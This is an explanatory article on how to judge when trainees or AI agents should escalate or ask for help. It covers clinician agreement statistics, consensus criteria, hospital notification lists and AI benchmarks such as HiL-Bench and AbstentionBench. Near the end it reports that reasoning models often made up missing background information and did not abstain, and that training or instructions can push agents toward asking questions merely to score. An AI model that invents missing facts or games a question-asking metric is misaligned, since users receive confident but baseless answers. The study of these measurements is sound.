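Van den Broek-Altenburg and colleagues report a kappa of 0.68 for rheumatologists' judgments of 102 referrals, but their own figures give a much lower value. Observed agreement was 84.3% and 72.2% was expected by chance, so kappa is (0.843 − 0.722)/(1 − 0.722), or 0.44.

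In the Irish study, a general practitioner and an emergency consultant agreed on 73% of visits, with a kappa of 0.34. The general practitioner called 18% of the visits an inappropriate use of the department, and the consultant 35%. When pairs of local doctors reviewed the same visits, the general practitioners called 45% inappropriate and their counterparts 28%, with a kappa of 0.15, so specialty alone doesn't explain the disagreement. Three emergency consultants also reviewed the 136 visits on which the national reviewers had not reached consensus, and called 32%, 40% and 51% of them inappropriate. The highest kappa between any two of the three was 0.22, which probably understates their agreement on an ordinary mix of visits, because these cases had already divided reviewers.

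Specialists who share a field and have clearer cases agree more often. In *From risk classification to clinical action*, five experts reviewed 20 cases of people with diabetes at risk of foot ulcers. They all assigned the same risk category in every case, but they all chose the same referral option, out of four, in only 11 cases (kappa about 0.57). After the experts resolved their differences and settled on an answer key, two other reviewers agreed completely on the referral advice in 100 AI answers. This shows that people could apply the key consistently, but a different panel might have written a different key.

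In *Preliminary accuracy, inter- and intra-rater reliability of a 4-point cervical artery dissection*, five raters also had a kappa of 0.57 when deciding whether to refer patients who might have a tear in a neck artery. *The level of agreement regarding patient disposition between emergency physicians and consultants* (Iwata, Yamanaka and Kitagawa, 2013) found a higher kappa of 0.76, but it measured agreement about where patients should go after a consultation. Doctors could agree to admit someone and still disagree about whether the emergency physician had needed to ask.

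### Ratings of performance and readiness

Much larger datasets exist on how supervisors rate trainees' work. Researchers use them to estimate how much of the variance in the ratings comes from the trainee, the supervisor and the case. *Direct observation of procedural skills (DOPS) assessment in diagnostic gastroscopy* (Siau, Crossley and colleagues, 2019) does this for 10,086 ratings of British trainees learning to examine the stomach with a camera.

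| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Differences in ability between trainees | 31% |
| Some assessors are stricter than others | 8% |
| An assessor rates a particular trainee unusually high or low | 18% |
| Variation from case to case, and remaining error | 43% |

A single rating therefore has a reliability of 0.31 as a measure of the trainee. Six assessors who each watch one procedure raise it to 0.73, but one assessor who watches 20 procedures raises it only to 0.53. Watching more procedures averages out differences in case difficulty, but the single assessor's strictness and opinion of the trainee still affect every rating.

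The trainee's share was similar in *Dependability of Entrustable Professional Activity Portfolios in Otorhinolaryngology Residency* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026), which covers 45,526 ratings of ear, nose and throat residents in Taiwan. Differences between residents accounted for 26.9% of the variance, differences in strictness between raters for 10.8%, and raters' views of particular residents for 10.4%. The researchers estimate that 30 ratings from six raters, spread over several kinds of work, would bring dependability to 0.80.

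*Teaching and assessing intra-operative consultations in competency-based medical education* (Gomes, Driman and colleagues, 2021) reports a much weaker signal. Among pathology residents who examined tissue while the patient was still in surgery, differences between residents accounted for only 5% of the variance in scores. The study had only 12 residents and 73 usable forms, and the average score was 4.72 out of 5, which left little room for anyone to stand out. Some supervisors admitted to leniency or to favouring residents they knew well, and supervisors sometimes did not fill in the form after a poor performance.

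In these studies, supervisors rated trainees' performance or readiness for independent work, not single escalations. The studies were designed to rank trainees, so they treat variation between cases as noise, but a scorer who wants to label cases needs to detect that variation. In the Taiwanese study, no two supervisors rated the same encounter, so its leftover variance of 40.1% doesn't show how much they would have disagreed about one. The ratings do suggest that a trainee's score depends enough on which supervisor gives it to matter, and that a programme should not let one attending judge all of a resident's calls.

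### Why supervisors disagree

The attending who judges whether a call was warranted may be the person it woke. In the cost rule, the burden of the call, *A*, then falls on the judge, who may give it more weight than the hospital would. The same problem can arise when a department judges the referrals it receives, as in *Adequacy of electronic and in-person referrals to endocrinology*, where four endocrinologists assessed referrals to their own department. They sensibly agreed on criteria in advance and took no part in managing the referrals they assessed. But they did not measure how often they agreed with each other, and no outside reviewer checked whether they were stricter because the referrals added to their department's work.

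Some judges also treat the request itself as a sign of weakness. Loo and colleagues, citing earlier research, write that residents who call for help are often "perceived as weak". Kennedy and colleagues observed trainees building a case for the importance of their requests and directing them to particular team members. An attending can think help was more necessary when a resident argues the case well than when a resident with an equal need stumbles over the details. If residents call an unapproachable attending only in emergencies, that attending will hear mostly warranted calls and may conclude that residents judge well. A scorer can reduce these effects by having attendings who did not take the call judge a written summary of the case.

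Attendings may also apply one standard when they answer a survey and another when they leave for the night. Loo and colleagues asked residents what they would do if an attending said "page me if you need me" on the way out. About half said they would rarely or never call, and another 41% said they would call only sometimes. Attendings predicted similar answers, but they wanted more calls than they expected to get. Of the nine phrases in the survey, only an explicit request for a call about every admission or major change significantly increased the number of calls residents said they would make. If an attending later says that a resident who didn't call should have, the scorer should check what the attending told the resident that evening.

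Two people can also see the same case differently because they attend to different parts of it. In Castanelli and colleagues' study, one anaesthesia trainee needed guidance with an unfamiliar way of giving a spinal anaesthetic. The trainee considered that help crucial and gave a rating of 2, but the supervisor thought it minimal and gave a 7. A judge rating the whole case would probably call the request for help unneeded, while one rating the moment when the first attempts failed would call it warranted.

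Supervisors may also disagree about what a call is for. A general practice trainee interviewed by Sturman and colleagues wanted her supervisor to feel a patient's abdomen. He asked what she thought should happen. She said the patient should go to hospital, and he agreed but seemed to wonder why he needed to come. She still thought a second opinion was useful while she was learning. A supervisor who considers only whether the trainee already had the right answer will label such calls unneeded.

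### How many supervisors are enough

Averaging several judgments reduces the effect of any one supervisor's slips. If one judge has reliability *r*, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of *k* judges:

*R* = *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

If *r* is 0.3, the average rating of ten judges has a reliability of 3/3.7, or 0.81, while that of nine falls just short of 0.8. At five minutes a case, ten attendings would need more than 80 hours in total to judge 100 cases. If *r* is about 0.57, close to the kappas for foot and neck referrals, three judges are enough for a reliability of roughly 0.8. A programme should therefore measure agreement on a small pilot sample before deciding how many attendings to recruit.

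The formula applies to the average of the judges' ratings, so a scorer should keep that average instead of immediately reducing it to a majority verdict. Votes of six to four and ten to none both produce the label "warranted", but the narrow vote is weak evidence that a resident who did not ask for help made a mistake.

The formula also assumes that judges are interchangeable and make independent errors. Ten attendings trained in a hospital where good residents are expected to cope alone may all underrate the need for a call for help. Adding an eleventh from the same hospital would make their average more stable but not more accurate. Including judges from other hospitals would help expose the shared bias.

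### People and models as judges of AI agents

An AI agent's supervisor is its user or operator, but most people who judge agents in research are hired annotators or the researchers themselves. Researchers often use a language model to extend these judgments to thousands of cases.

In *Accurate but Not Humble* (2026), three people labelled whether each of 50 final answers from agents that had met conflicting information counted as escalating. They agreed on 85.3% of the labels, with a kappa of 0.63. They judged whether the agent had escalated, not whether it should have. Even that can be hard to label when an agent raises a problem in the middle of a written answer.

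GPT-5, the study's automatic judge, matched the majority of the three people on 72% of those answers. That is 13 points below the human rate of agreement, although the researchers describe the two as close. In a sample divided about evenly between escalations and other answers, 72% corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.44. The researchers deliberately included hard cases, so agreement should be higher on the full set. Even so, GPT-5 would mislabel enough answers to affect a comparison between two agents with similar scores.

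People agree much more when the question is narrow. *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026) reports that two of its authors labelled 80 queries as clear or ambiguous and disagreed on only four, for a kappa of 0.875. All four came from a group of 20 that the researchers had classed as clear but hard. Whether a query has more than one meaning depends largely on its wording, but deciding whether to ask about it also requires judging how bad an unnecessary question would be compared with failing to ask a needed one.

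In *Asking for What Was Never Requested* (2026), two AI models compared 280 pairs of possible questions to a user. Their agreement was 0.88 on which question went further beyond what the user had said, but only 0.56 on which was better to ask next. Like the experts on diabetic feet, the models agreed more on description than on what to do.

A model that agrees well with people may be applying the wrong people's standard. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 online workers rated 900 replies from AI assistants. OpenAI's o3 agreed more closely with the workers' average rating (agreement coefficient 0.58) than individual workers did with the average of the others (0.32). *HumanAgencyBench* covers assistants' behaviour generally, not just escalation, and warns that the workers are not a source of ground truth. For an agent that asks before changing a company's database, the standard should come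 from the people who run that database.

In *iPrefBench* (2026), researchers first list the information that only the user can supply, and a model acting as judge then matches each of the agent's questions to that list. The judge doesn't have to decide whether a question was worth asking, but the score depends on whether the list is complete.

It is easy to run a model judge many times and average the results, but the Spearman-Brown formula's predictions are less reassuring here than they are for people, because repeated runs of one model are likely to share misunderstandings that averaging would not remove. Before using a model as the judge, a scorer should compare its judgments with those of the agent's real supervisors on cases where the supervisors agree with each other, and separately check how many warranted escalations it misses.

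### Noise or a different threshold

Suppose two attendings agree that a resident has an 85% chance of being right about a patient. One considers a mistake 4 times as bad as a call, which sets the threshold for acting alone at 75%, so he thinks the resident should act alone. The other considers it 10 times as bad, which sets the threshold at 90%, so he thinks she should call. Neither has misread the case. The hospital has to decide how much worse a mistake is than a call, and averaging the attendings' answers would only hide that decision.

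The pattern of disagreement can help distinguish a difference in thresholds from noise. If both attendings estimate the chance of error in the same way but apply different thresholds, every case on the shorter list will also be on the longer one. Suppose one marks ten of 100 cases, and the other marks the same ten plus ten more. They agree on 90% of cases, and kappa is 0.62, although neither has made a mistake. When they mark ten each and share only three, as in the earlier example, different thresholds cannot explain the result, because each left out seven cases that the other thought needed a call. They must be reading the cases differently, weighing different harms or judging inconsistently.

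The scorer can find out more by giving each attending some of the same cases again a few weeks later. An attending who changes many answers is judging inconsistently, and averaging will help. If the answers hold steady but differ from a colleague's, the scorer should ask both attendings how likely the resident was to be wrong and how likely an error would have to be before they wanted a call. They may come to agree on the first question once they look at the same evidence. They will probably still disagree about the threshold, and that may be defensible if one attending lives an hour away or looks after sicker patients.

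Another option is to ask whether the resident's decision was reasonable, rather than whether the judge would have made the same one. In *Assessing patient safety in a pediatric telemedicine setting*, two doctors did this for 339 remote consultations, in which physicians decided, among other things, whether to send a child to the emergency department. They disagreed on 12 (kappa of about 0.72). A judge using this standard can accept a decision that falls between two sensible thresholds. But a resident whose decisions are always barely reasonable will look as good as one who consistently makes the best choice.

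To compare residents who work for different attendings, a programme needs a common threshold, and it has to tell the residents what that threshold is. A resident should not lose marks for following her own attending's stricter or looser instructions. Loo and colleagues' department has since put explicit phrases such as "I want to be called on every patient admission" into its policies, and the Boston hospital has written formal guidelines on when residents should call. The hospital already had some guidelines, but more than 60% of its residents had not known about them.

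## Writing criteria for when to escalate

A hospital that wants the same threshold for all its residents can write down in advance which events require a call. The scorer then checks each case against the list instead of asking attendings what they would have wanted. Hospitals often choose the events by questioning a panel of experienced doctors in stages.

### From scattered opinions to a list

RAND, an American research organisation, developed the Delphi method in the late 1940s and early 1950s to explore whether experts agree. In a typical version, panellists first answer open questions without seeing each other's replies. The organisers sort the answers into categories and send these back to the panel to rate. An item becomes a criterion if enough panellists rate it highly.

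Heidemann, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2019) used two rounds of surveys to write *Inpatient Cross-Cover Consensus Recommendations for Medical and Surgical Residents*, which gives guidance for residents looking after another team's patients. They invited 60 of their contacts, all senior doctors or chief residents in the American Midwest. Forty answered the first survey, which asked, among other things, when a resident should contact an attending overnight. The researchers sorted the replies to all their questions into 47 categories, but accidentally left one, medical error, out of the second survey.

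Thirty people completed that second survey. They rated each possible reason to contact an attending from 1 (never) to 5 (every time). The researchers counted a 4 or 5 as agreement and required 80% agreement for high consensus.

| Reason to contact the attending overnight | Share rating it 4 or 5 | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| The patient dies | 97% | 4.8 |
| The level of care changes, such as a move to intensive care | 93% | 4.7 |
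| Staff call a code (usually a cardiac arrest) or the rapid response team | 90% | 4.4 |
| The patient leaves hospital unexpectedly | 83% | 4.3 |
| The resident "has questions or concerns about what to do" | 77% | 4.3 |
| The plan of care changes significantly | 70% | 4.0 |

The four reasons that passed are events that anyone on the ward can see and a scorer can find in the patient's record. The resident's own uncertainty did not pass, although deference, the general disposition to ask for help when one should, is mainly meant to track it. A list of only the items that passed would therefore measure whether residents report events, but would miss much of the judgment the score is meant to measure.

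However, the panel did not reject calls about uncertainty. With 30 raters, the difference between 83% and 77% is two people, and both items had the same average rating. Some of the seven who did not endorse the item may have thought that "questions or concerns" covers trivial matters, or that the resident should ask a more senior resident first. A narrower item, such as being unable to choose between two treatments when the choice cannot wait until morning, might have passed. A programme that adopts such a list should keep the percentages next to the items, so that nobody assumes the panel judged a call unnecessary when the item only narrowly missed agreement.

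### Rating narrowly described cases

In the RAND/UCLA appropriateness method, which RAND developed with UCLA clinicians, a panel rates many specific situations instead of a few broad reasons. Panellists review the evidence, rate each situation from 1 (highly inappropriate) to 9 (highly appropriate), meet to discuss where they differ, and rate everything again. They do not have to reach agreement at the meeting.

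*The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues) includes a sample form that groups heart patients by which arteries are diseased and how well the heart pumps, with a separate rating for each combination. A hospital could group pneumonia patients by how far their blood pressure has fallen (three bands), whether fluids have raised it, and whether the resident is in her first or final year. The panel would then rate how appropriate a call for help is in each of the twelve resulting situations.

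A call counts as appropriate if the panel's median rating is 7 to 9, inappropriate if it is 1 to 3, and uncertain if it is in between. A call also counts as uncertain if the panel disagrees. *Definitions of measurement of agreement for different panel sizes* defines disagreement in a panel of eight to ten as at least three members giving ratings of 1 to 3 and at least three giving ratings of 7 to 9. Suppose nine attendings rate a call at 2, 2, 3, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 8. The median is 7, and a simple vote would favour the call by six to three, but the split makes the case uncertain. A scorer can leave such cases out, or accept either choice, instead of penalising a resident for agreeing with three of the nine attendings.

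Dividing cases finely makes it easier for raters to contradict themselves. An attending might want a call for a small drop in blood pressure but not for a larger one in an otherwise identical patient. *The consistency of panelists' appropriateness ratings* looked for such contradictions in a panel on rectal cancer treatment. For situations before surgery, the contradiction rate fell from 5.62% to 2.25% after the panel met. In the second round, there were no contradictions when the two situations appeared on the same page of the rating form, so a hospital should print similar cases side by side.

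### Notification lists and trigger cards

Most residents on a night shift couldn't search through hundreds of rated situations, so hospitals give them short lists. Penn Medicine's *Department of surgery housestaff policies* requires the team to notify the attending surgeon immediately, at any hour, of events including a death, a code, a transfer to intensive care, a new admission and an unscheduled return to the operating room. It requires "timely" notification of a second group of events, including unplanned intubation, errors that need treatment, and a trainee's worry that a case has become too complicated to manage.

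Penn therefore includes the reason that narrowly missed the threshold in Heidemann and colleagues' study, though in the less urgent group. It is still hard to score, because an auditor can find every transfer to intensive care and check whether the attending was told, but no record shows that a resident was worried and kept quiet.

Notification lists also specify only when to call, not when to refrain. Penn's list of immediate triggers is explicitly incomplete, and under the University of Minnesota Department of Surgery's *Supervision Policy*, residents are also expected to call about unlisted issues as needed. A scorer can use such a list to find missed escalations among the listed events, and so calculate recall for those events. The scorer can't use it to calculate precision, because a call may be warranted even if its reason is not listed.

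The best evidence that lists change behaviour comes from surgical services at four Harvard teaching hospitals. In *Communication practices on 4 Harvard surgical services* (2009), researchers asked residents about a predefined set of critical events. MDedge's *Explicit Guidelines Improve Resident-Attending Communication* reports that residents had not told the attending about 26 of 80 events (33%), and thought safe care did not require passing on 61 of the 80 (76%). Yet in 18 of the 54 cases where they did talk to the attending, the conversation changed how the team managed the patient.

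The hospitals then agreed on a list of triggers, which included unstable blood pressure or heart rhythm, unplanned transfusion and a trainee's concern. They gave residents a pocket card, trained them to use the list and sent reminders. When Arriaga, Elbardissi and colleagues repeated the audit, residents had failed to pass on 1 of 47 events (2%).

That is a large drop, even though the sample is small enough that the true rate could plausibly be as high as 11%. CRICO's *A Policy-Based Intervention for the Reduction of Communication Breakdowns* (2011) describes a comparison of the same services before and after the change, so other developments at the hospitals may account for some of the improvement. The card was also only one part of the programme. Most importantly for a scorer, the audit counted events that the researchers had defined. It shows that residents became much better at reporting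 those events, but not whether they became better at noticing a patient in trouble for some other reason or made more unnecessary calls.

CRICO's *Surgery Algorithm*, the page where the insurer published the card, gives the card's main message as "if you have to check the card, call the attending". This is good advice, because a resident who wonders whether an event counts already has a reason to ask. But a scorer can't apply it without knowing which residents thought of checking the card. CRICO's *July Safety Salute* says the guidelines "should not be construed as a standard of care". The surgeons wrote them to get residents and attendings talking, so a programme that grades residents by them needs to show separately that they are good enough for grading.

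### Written rules for customer-service agents

*SCOPE* (2026), by Mazza and Levi of the AI company Plurai, pairs 371 customer-support conversations with a rule for when the AI agent should escalate. Escalation is warranted when the customer has raised the same unresolved request at least three times, in the same words or different ones. A message that adds a new question, constraint or piece of information does not count. The agent passes if its last reply escalates when the rule requires it and does not escalate otherwise.

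Even this rule takes some interpretation, because someone has to decide whether "Where is my money?" repeats "Has the refund gone through?" or asks something new. When Mazza and Levi had AI models judge the conversations, GPT-5.5 matched the correct label 89% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 78%. A much smaller model, GPT-5.4-nano, was right 56% of the time when it applied the whole rule at once. Its accuracy rose to 82% when Mazza and Levi's system split the rule into narrow questions and combined the answers with ordinary code. These figures measure how accurately models can judge whether an agent followed the rule, not how well agents escalate.

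The rule also has gaps that perfect auditing would not reveal. Suppose a customer writes once that a stranger has emptied her account. An agent that immediately transfers her to the fraud team fails because she has not raised the request three times, while an agent that offers her a general article about passwords passes. The company could add fraud as a separate trigger, but someone would have to think of it first.

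### A health chatbot and the triage scale

A chatbot that advises people about their symptoms escalates by sending them to a doctor, and it has to decide how urgently they need to go. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on this decision in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote two versions of each of 30 medical scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added test or examination results. They then made 16 variants of each of these 60 cases by changing the patient's race and sex, whether a friend or relative had offered a misleading opinion, and whether the patient had trouble getting care, which produced 960 replies.

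The chatbot had to choose one of four levels: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three physicians independently assigned the correct levels using published guidelines and their own expertise, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.90. For half of the cases, they accepted two neighbouring levels. In the other half, where only one level was right, the chatbot's advice was not urgent enough (under-triage) in 33 of 64 replies about emergencies (51.6%). It was too urgent (over-triage) in 83 of 128 replies about patients who could stay at home (64.8%), usually by one level.

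The emergency figure is based on only four cases of either worsening asthma or diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, the chatbot did not under-triage in any of its 128 replies. The figure is therefore a reason for caution about emergencies that become apparent gradually, but it is a poor estimate of how often the chatbot misses emergencies in general.

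In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave six other AI models the 60 cases without the 16 variations. With the original prompt, the models under-triaged the four emergency cases in 17% of replies. When the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's voice and let the models answer freely, the rate rose to 50%. When they kept the rewritten cases but required a single-letter answer, it fell to 21%.

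The AI judges put every free-text reply that counted as under-triage in the category "within 24 to 48 hours". In many of these replies, the model urged the patient to see someone the same day, and to go straight to the emergency department if, for instance, a ketone test came back high. The scale has no level for "today", and the judges were told to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions attached to it, so a sensible conditional plan counted as a missed emergency. Some of the difference between formats may still reflect worse advice, because the models wrote a new answer for each one.

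The labels were also open to dispute. A clinician who reviewed a sample of the replies disagreed that the asthma cases required the emergency department. One outside doctor can't overturn the judgment of three, but all three were authors on the study and one had compiled the guidelines they used, so their high kappa is only weak evidence that other doctors would agree. Disputed labels can also carry over into other studies. *OpenEvidence Errs on the Safe Side in a Structured Test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) reused the same 60 cases to evaluate a tool for physicians.

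A scorer can make a scale less brittle by deciding in advance which neighbouring answers to accept. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, 77.3% of ChatGPT-5.5's answers to questions about breathing problems matched the reference level exactly, and 88.7% matched either that level or an alternative the researchers had approved beforehand. Readers need both figures to see how much of the score depends on accepting those alternatives.

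### Cases the rules do not settle

Written rules improve agreement mainly where they refer to something everyone can observe. Two auditors will rarely disagree about whether a patient died, but they are more likely to disagree about whether a patient was "unstable" or "urgent", even when they use an official scale. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, nurses and physicians rated children on the same written five-level scale and agreed in only 53.1% of cases (kappa 0.42).

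When the rules are clear, a trainee can score well just by following them. A resident can call about every event on the card and never recognise a patient who is getting sicker in a way the card doesn't mention. Whether the card requires a call may also have little to do with her judgment. Penn's list would require a call as soon as the man with pneumonia was admitted, whatever happened to his blood pressure. If he had already been in hospital under another team, none of the four events that passed in Heidemann and colleagues' study would have happened to him, so his falling blood pressure would not have required a call.

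Rules can also mark a sensible exception as an error. Suppose an attending sees a dying patient at ten in the evening, agrees on a plan with the family and asks the resident not to phone when the patient dies. If the resident follows that instruction, a scorer using the list would count a missed escalation. The scorer should let a documented instruction from the attending override the list, and should record the override so that others can check it.

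Defenders of written criteria can reply that the rules need to settle only the easy cases. When a listed event occurs and nobody claims an exception, the scorer can accept the list's label. If a RAND/UCLA panel has rated a call as clearly inappropriate in a given situation, the scorer can label the case as one to handle alone. Everything else, including a sample of the cases the resident handled without calling, goes to a panel of attendings.

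If rules settle 70 of 100 cases, ten attendings who each spend five minutes on each of the other 30 need 25 hours in total, instead of more than 80 for all 100. But attendings will tend to agree least on those 30, as when the Irish emergency consultants reviewed visits that other doctors had already disagreed about. The panel should be free to return "uncertain", and the scorer should not force those cases into either column.

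The scorer should also report recall separately for listed events and for other cases where the panel wanted a call. If a resident reports all 20 listed events on her shifts but asks for help in only 3 of the 10 other cases, her overall recall is 23 out of 30, or 77%. Her recall on the cases she had to judge for herself is 30%. When the panel keeps finding missed calls of the same kind, the hospital can add that situation to the list, but it should score earlier shifts by the list residents had at the time.

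## Building the need for help into test cases

A scorer who takes cases as they come has to decide afterwards which ones warranted a request for help. A tester can avoid much of that work by creating the need for help herself. She takes a complete task, removes something that only the supervisor can supply, and sees whether the test-taker asks for it. For the booking site, she might delete the sentence in the brief that promises a half refund to customers who cancel. If the agent then picks a refund rule itself, she can score a missed escalation without convening a panel.

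The label is reliable only if the removed detail affects the result, the supervisor knows it, and the test-taker has no way to find or guess it. If all three conditions hold, the test-taker has almost no chance of being right alone and the supervisor is almost certain to be right, so asking is warranted at practically any cost ratio above 1.

### How HiL-Bench hides information

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) describes 300 tasks of this kind built at Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI models. In half of them an agent must change real software, and in the other half it must query a database in SQL. The researchers took the tasks from two existing tests and had specialists insert three to five gaps, called blockers, into each task.

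Of the 1,131 blockers, 42% involve missing information, as in a task to count "quick pit stops" that doesn't say how short a stop must be. Another 36% are ambiguous requests, such as a filter for countries in the Middle East, which different users would define differently. The remaining 22% are contradictions, as when a request for statistics on northern California schools names schools in the south. Each blocker has one exact answer, which the researchers keep in a registry that the agent can't see. Reviewers rejected any blocker with a common default, such as three retries, because an experienced developer would guess the default.

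Each task then had to pass two checks. For the necessity check, models attempted the task with no way to ask for help, and their pass rate had to be 5% or lower. For the sufficiency check, models received all the answers in advance, and at least one model's pass rate had to approach 90%. If that model fails when it has to ask for the answers, the likely cause is that it did not get the ones it needed.

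The necessity check covers whole tasks, so it doesn't establish that each question within a task is needed. An agent that could guess each of four blockers correctly 47% of the time would still pass only about 5% of tasks (0.47⁴). The evidence for individual questions therefore rests on the human reviewers, who went over every task in five or six rounds. The check also applies only to the models the researchers tried. A later model might have seen some of the 200 public tasks in training, so a tester should repeat the check for each new model or use the 100 tasks that Scale AI keeps private.

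Agents come across most of the blockers while they work. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the blockers in the SQL tasks when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the task descriptions. A test that lets agents discover blockers as they work is closer to a resident's night shift than a test such as *SWE-Clar*, where the agent asks all its questions before it starts building.

The supervisor in HiL-Bench is an older language model, Llama 3.3 70B. It compares each question with the registry and returns the stored answer if the question targets a blocker. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". When the researchers checked this judge against human labels, 97% of the questions it accepted were relevant, and it accepted 91% of the relevant ones. Trinh and colleagues consider rejecting a good question more damaging than accepting a bad one, but their judge rejects good questions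 more often. If it rejected 9% of good questions at random, an agent that asked one good question about each of four blockers would get all four answers only 69% of the time, unless it rephrased rejected questions. The judge also matches each question to at most one blocker, so an agent that sensibly raises two problems in one message gets only one answer.

A sensible question about anything other than the need built into the test case, such as a request for permission to delete a table, lowers the agent's precision. The same is true of Li and colleagues' count of questions about omitted requirements. A tester could estimate how often sensible questions are rejected by having two people who know the work read a sample of the rejected questions.

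### What Ask-F1 rewards

HiL-Bench scores an agent with Ask-F1, which combines precision, counted over its questions, and recall, counted over the blockers:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall)

Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. In the researchers' example, an agent asks 50 questions about a task with five blockers, and four of the questions each address a different blocker. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.8 × 0.08/0.88, or 14.5%. An ordinary average would be 44%.

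The results below come from the May 2026 version of the paper. A model passes a task if at least one of three attempts is correct.

| Tasks | Model | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| SQL | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
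| SQL | GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| SQL | GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| Software | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |
| Software | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Software | GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Software | GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |

On SQL tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 had almost the same precision, but GPT-5.3-Codex asked about one in seven blockers, while Claude asked about three in five. A typical SQL task had four blockers. GPT-5.3-Codex averaged 1.0 question per task, while Gemini averaged 6.6 and wasted about two thirds of them. On the software tasks, three of the four models failed about a third of the time even with full information, so some of their failures reflect limits in programming ability rather than reluctance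 to ask.

The researchers later tested GPT-5.5, which scored 53% on precision, recall and Ask-F1 across both kinds of task and passed 29% of the tasks. In June 2026, that model was not on Scale AI's *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard. Claude Opus 4.7 was top with 27.67%, plus or minus 5.32 points, and three other models shared its rank. These scores exclude models released since then, so the strongest agents today may do better.

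Ask-F1 also weighs unneeded questions against missed blockers in a way that a hospital or company may not agree with. Suppose one agent faces ten blockers and asks six questions, each about a different blocker. Its precision is 100%, its recall 60% and its Ask-F1 75%. A second agent asks 20 questions and covers all ten blockers, which gives it 50% precision, 100% recall and an Ask-F1 of 67%, so it ranks below the first. But if every missed blocker leads to a wrong action that is as bad as asking ten questions, the first agent's total is equivalent to 6 + 40 = 46 questions and the second's to only 20. The first agent does better only if a wrong action is less than 3.5 times as bad as a question.

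HiL-Bench's pass rates similarly conflict with its Ask-F1 ranking. On SQL, GPT-5.5 has a slightly higher Ask-F1 than Claude Opus 4.6 (59% against 57%) but passed only 27% of the tasks, while Claude passed 39%. Claude's recall was nine points higher, and a single unresolved blocker is enough to fail a task.

### How instructions and training change the result

HiL-Bench agents are told in the system prompt that a knowledgeable human collaborator is available and that they should ask when they can't resolve something from their surroundings. A resident told before a test that an attending is available by phone would probably call more readily too.

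*HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. The researchers ran HiL-Bench tasks in commercial coding agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, first with standard settings and then with extra instructions about asking. With standard settings, Codex passed 7% of the tasks and Claude Code passed 3%. The researchers then told the agents that they must ask and would fail the task if they didn't. Codex went from about 0.5 questions per attempt to 4.7 and passed 53%. Claude Code asked only about one more question per attempt and passed 12%. The best instructions the researchers found for Claude Code raised its pass rate to 15%.

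Codex used the same model, GPT-5.5, before and after, so a score on this test measures a model and its instructions together. A company that wants to know how its agent will behave should test it with the instructions it will have at work.

Some of the instructions would also do harm outside the test. Under one version, agents had to ask a question even when the existing code implied the answer. This helped Claude Code because HiL-Bench's designers had kept the answers out of the code. On a real project, where the code often contains the answer, the same instruction would lead to many unnecessary escalations.

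Training on the test has a similar limitation. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, by giving it 0.3 points for each question that hit a blocker, taking away 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and adding a final reward for the share of blockers found. According to Scale AI, Ask-F1 rose by 28 points on SQL and 17 on software, and a model trained only on SQL also got better at asking about software. This transfer suggests the model learned something more general than a list of common SQL gaps. But even without the final reward, asking a question raises the expected score whenever it has more than a one in four chance of hitting a blocker. Every training task also had blockers, so the model might simply have learned to expect them.

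### Questions that have no answer

A simpler way to build in the need for help is to ask questions that nobody could answer from the information given. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines more than 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets with answerable ones. One example gives a dog's prescribed dose per kilogram and asks how much medicine to give her, but omits her weight. For some of the maths and science questions, the researchers kept the original problem as a control and removed the background from a second copy, leaving only the final question.

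An AI judge decided whether each reply abstained, which included asking for clarification, stating a caveat or saying "I don't know". It agreed with human labels 88% of the time. Across datasets, recall for the 20 models ranged from nearly perfect on questions with no known answer to almost zero on a set of medical questions with missing details. Larger versions of Meta's Llama model did hardly any better than the smallest.

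In the same study, two models trained for step-by-step reasoning abstained on 24% fewer of the questions that called for abstaining, on average, than the models they were built from. They often made up the missing background instead. All of these models are now old, so the finding may not apply to current ones.

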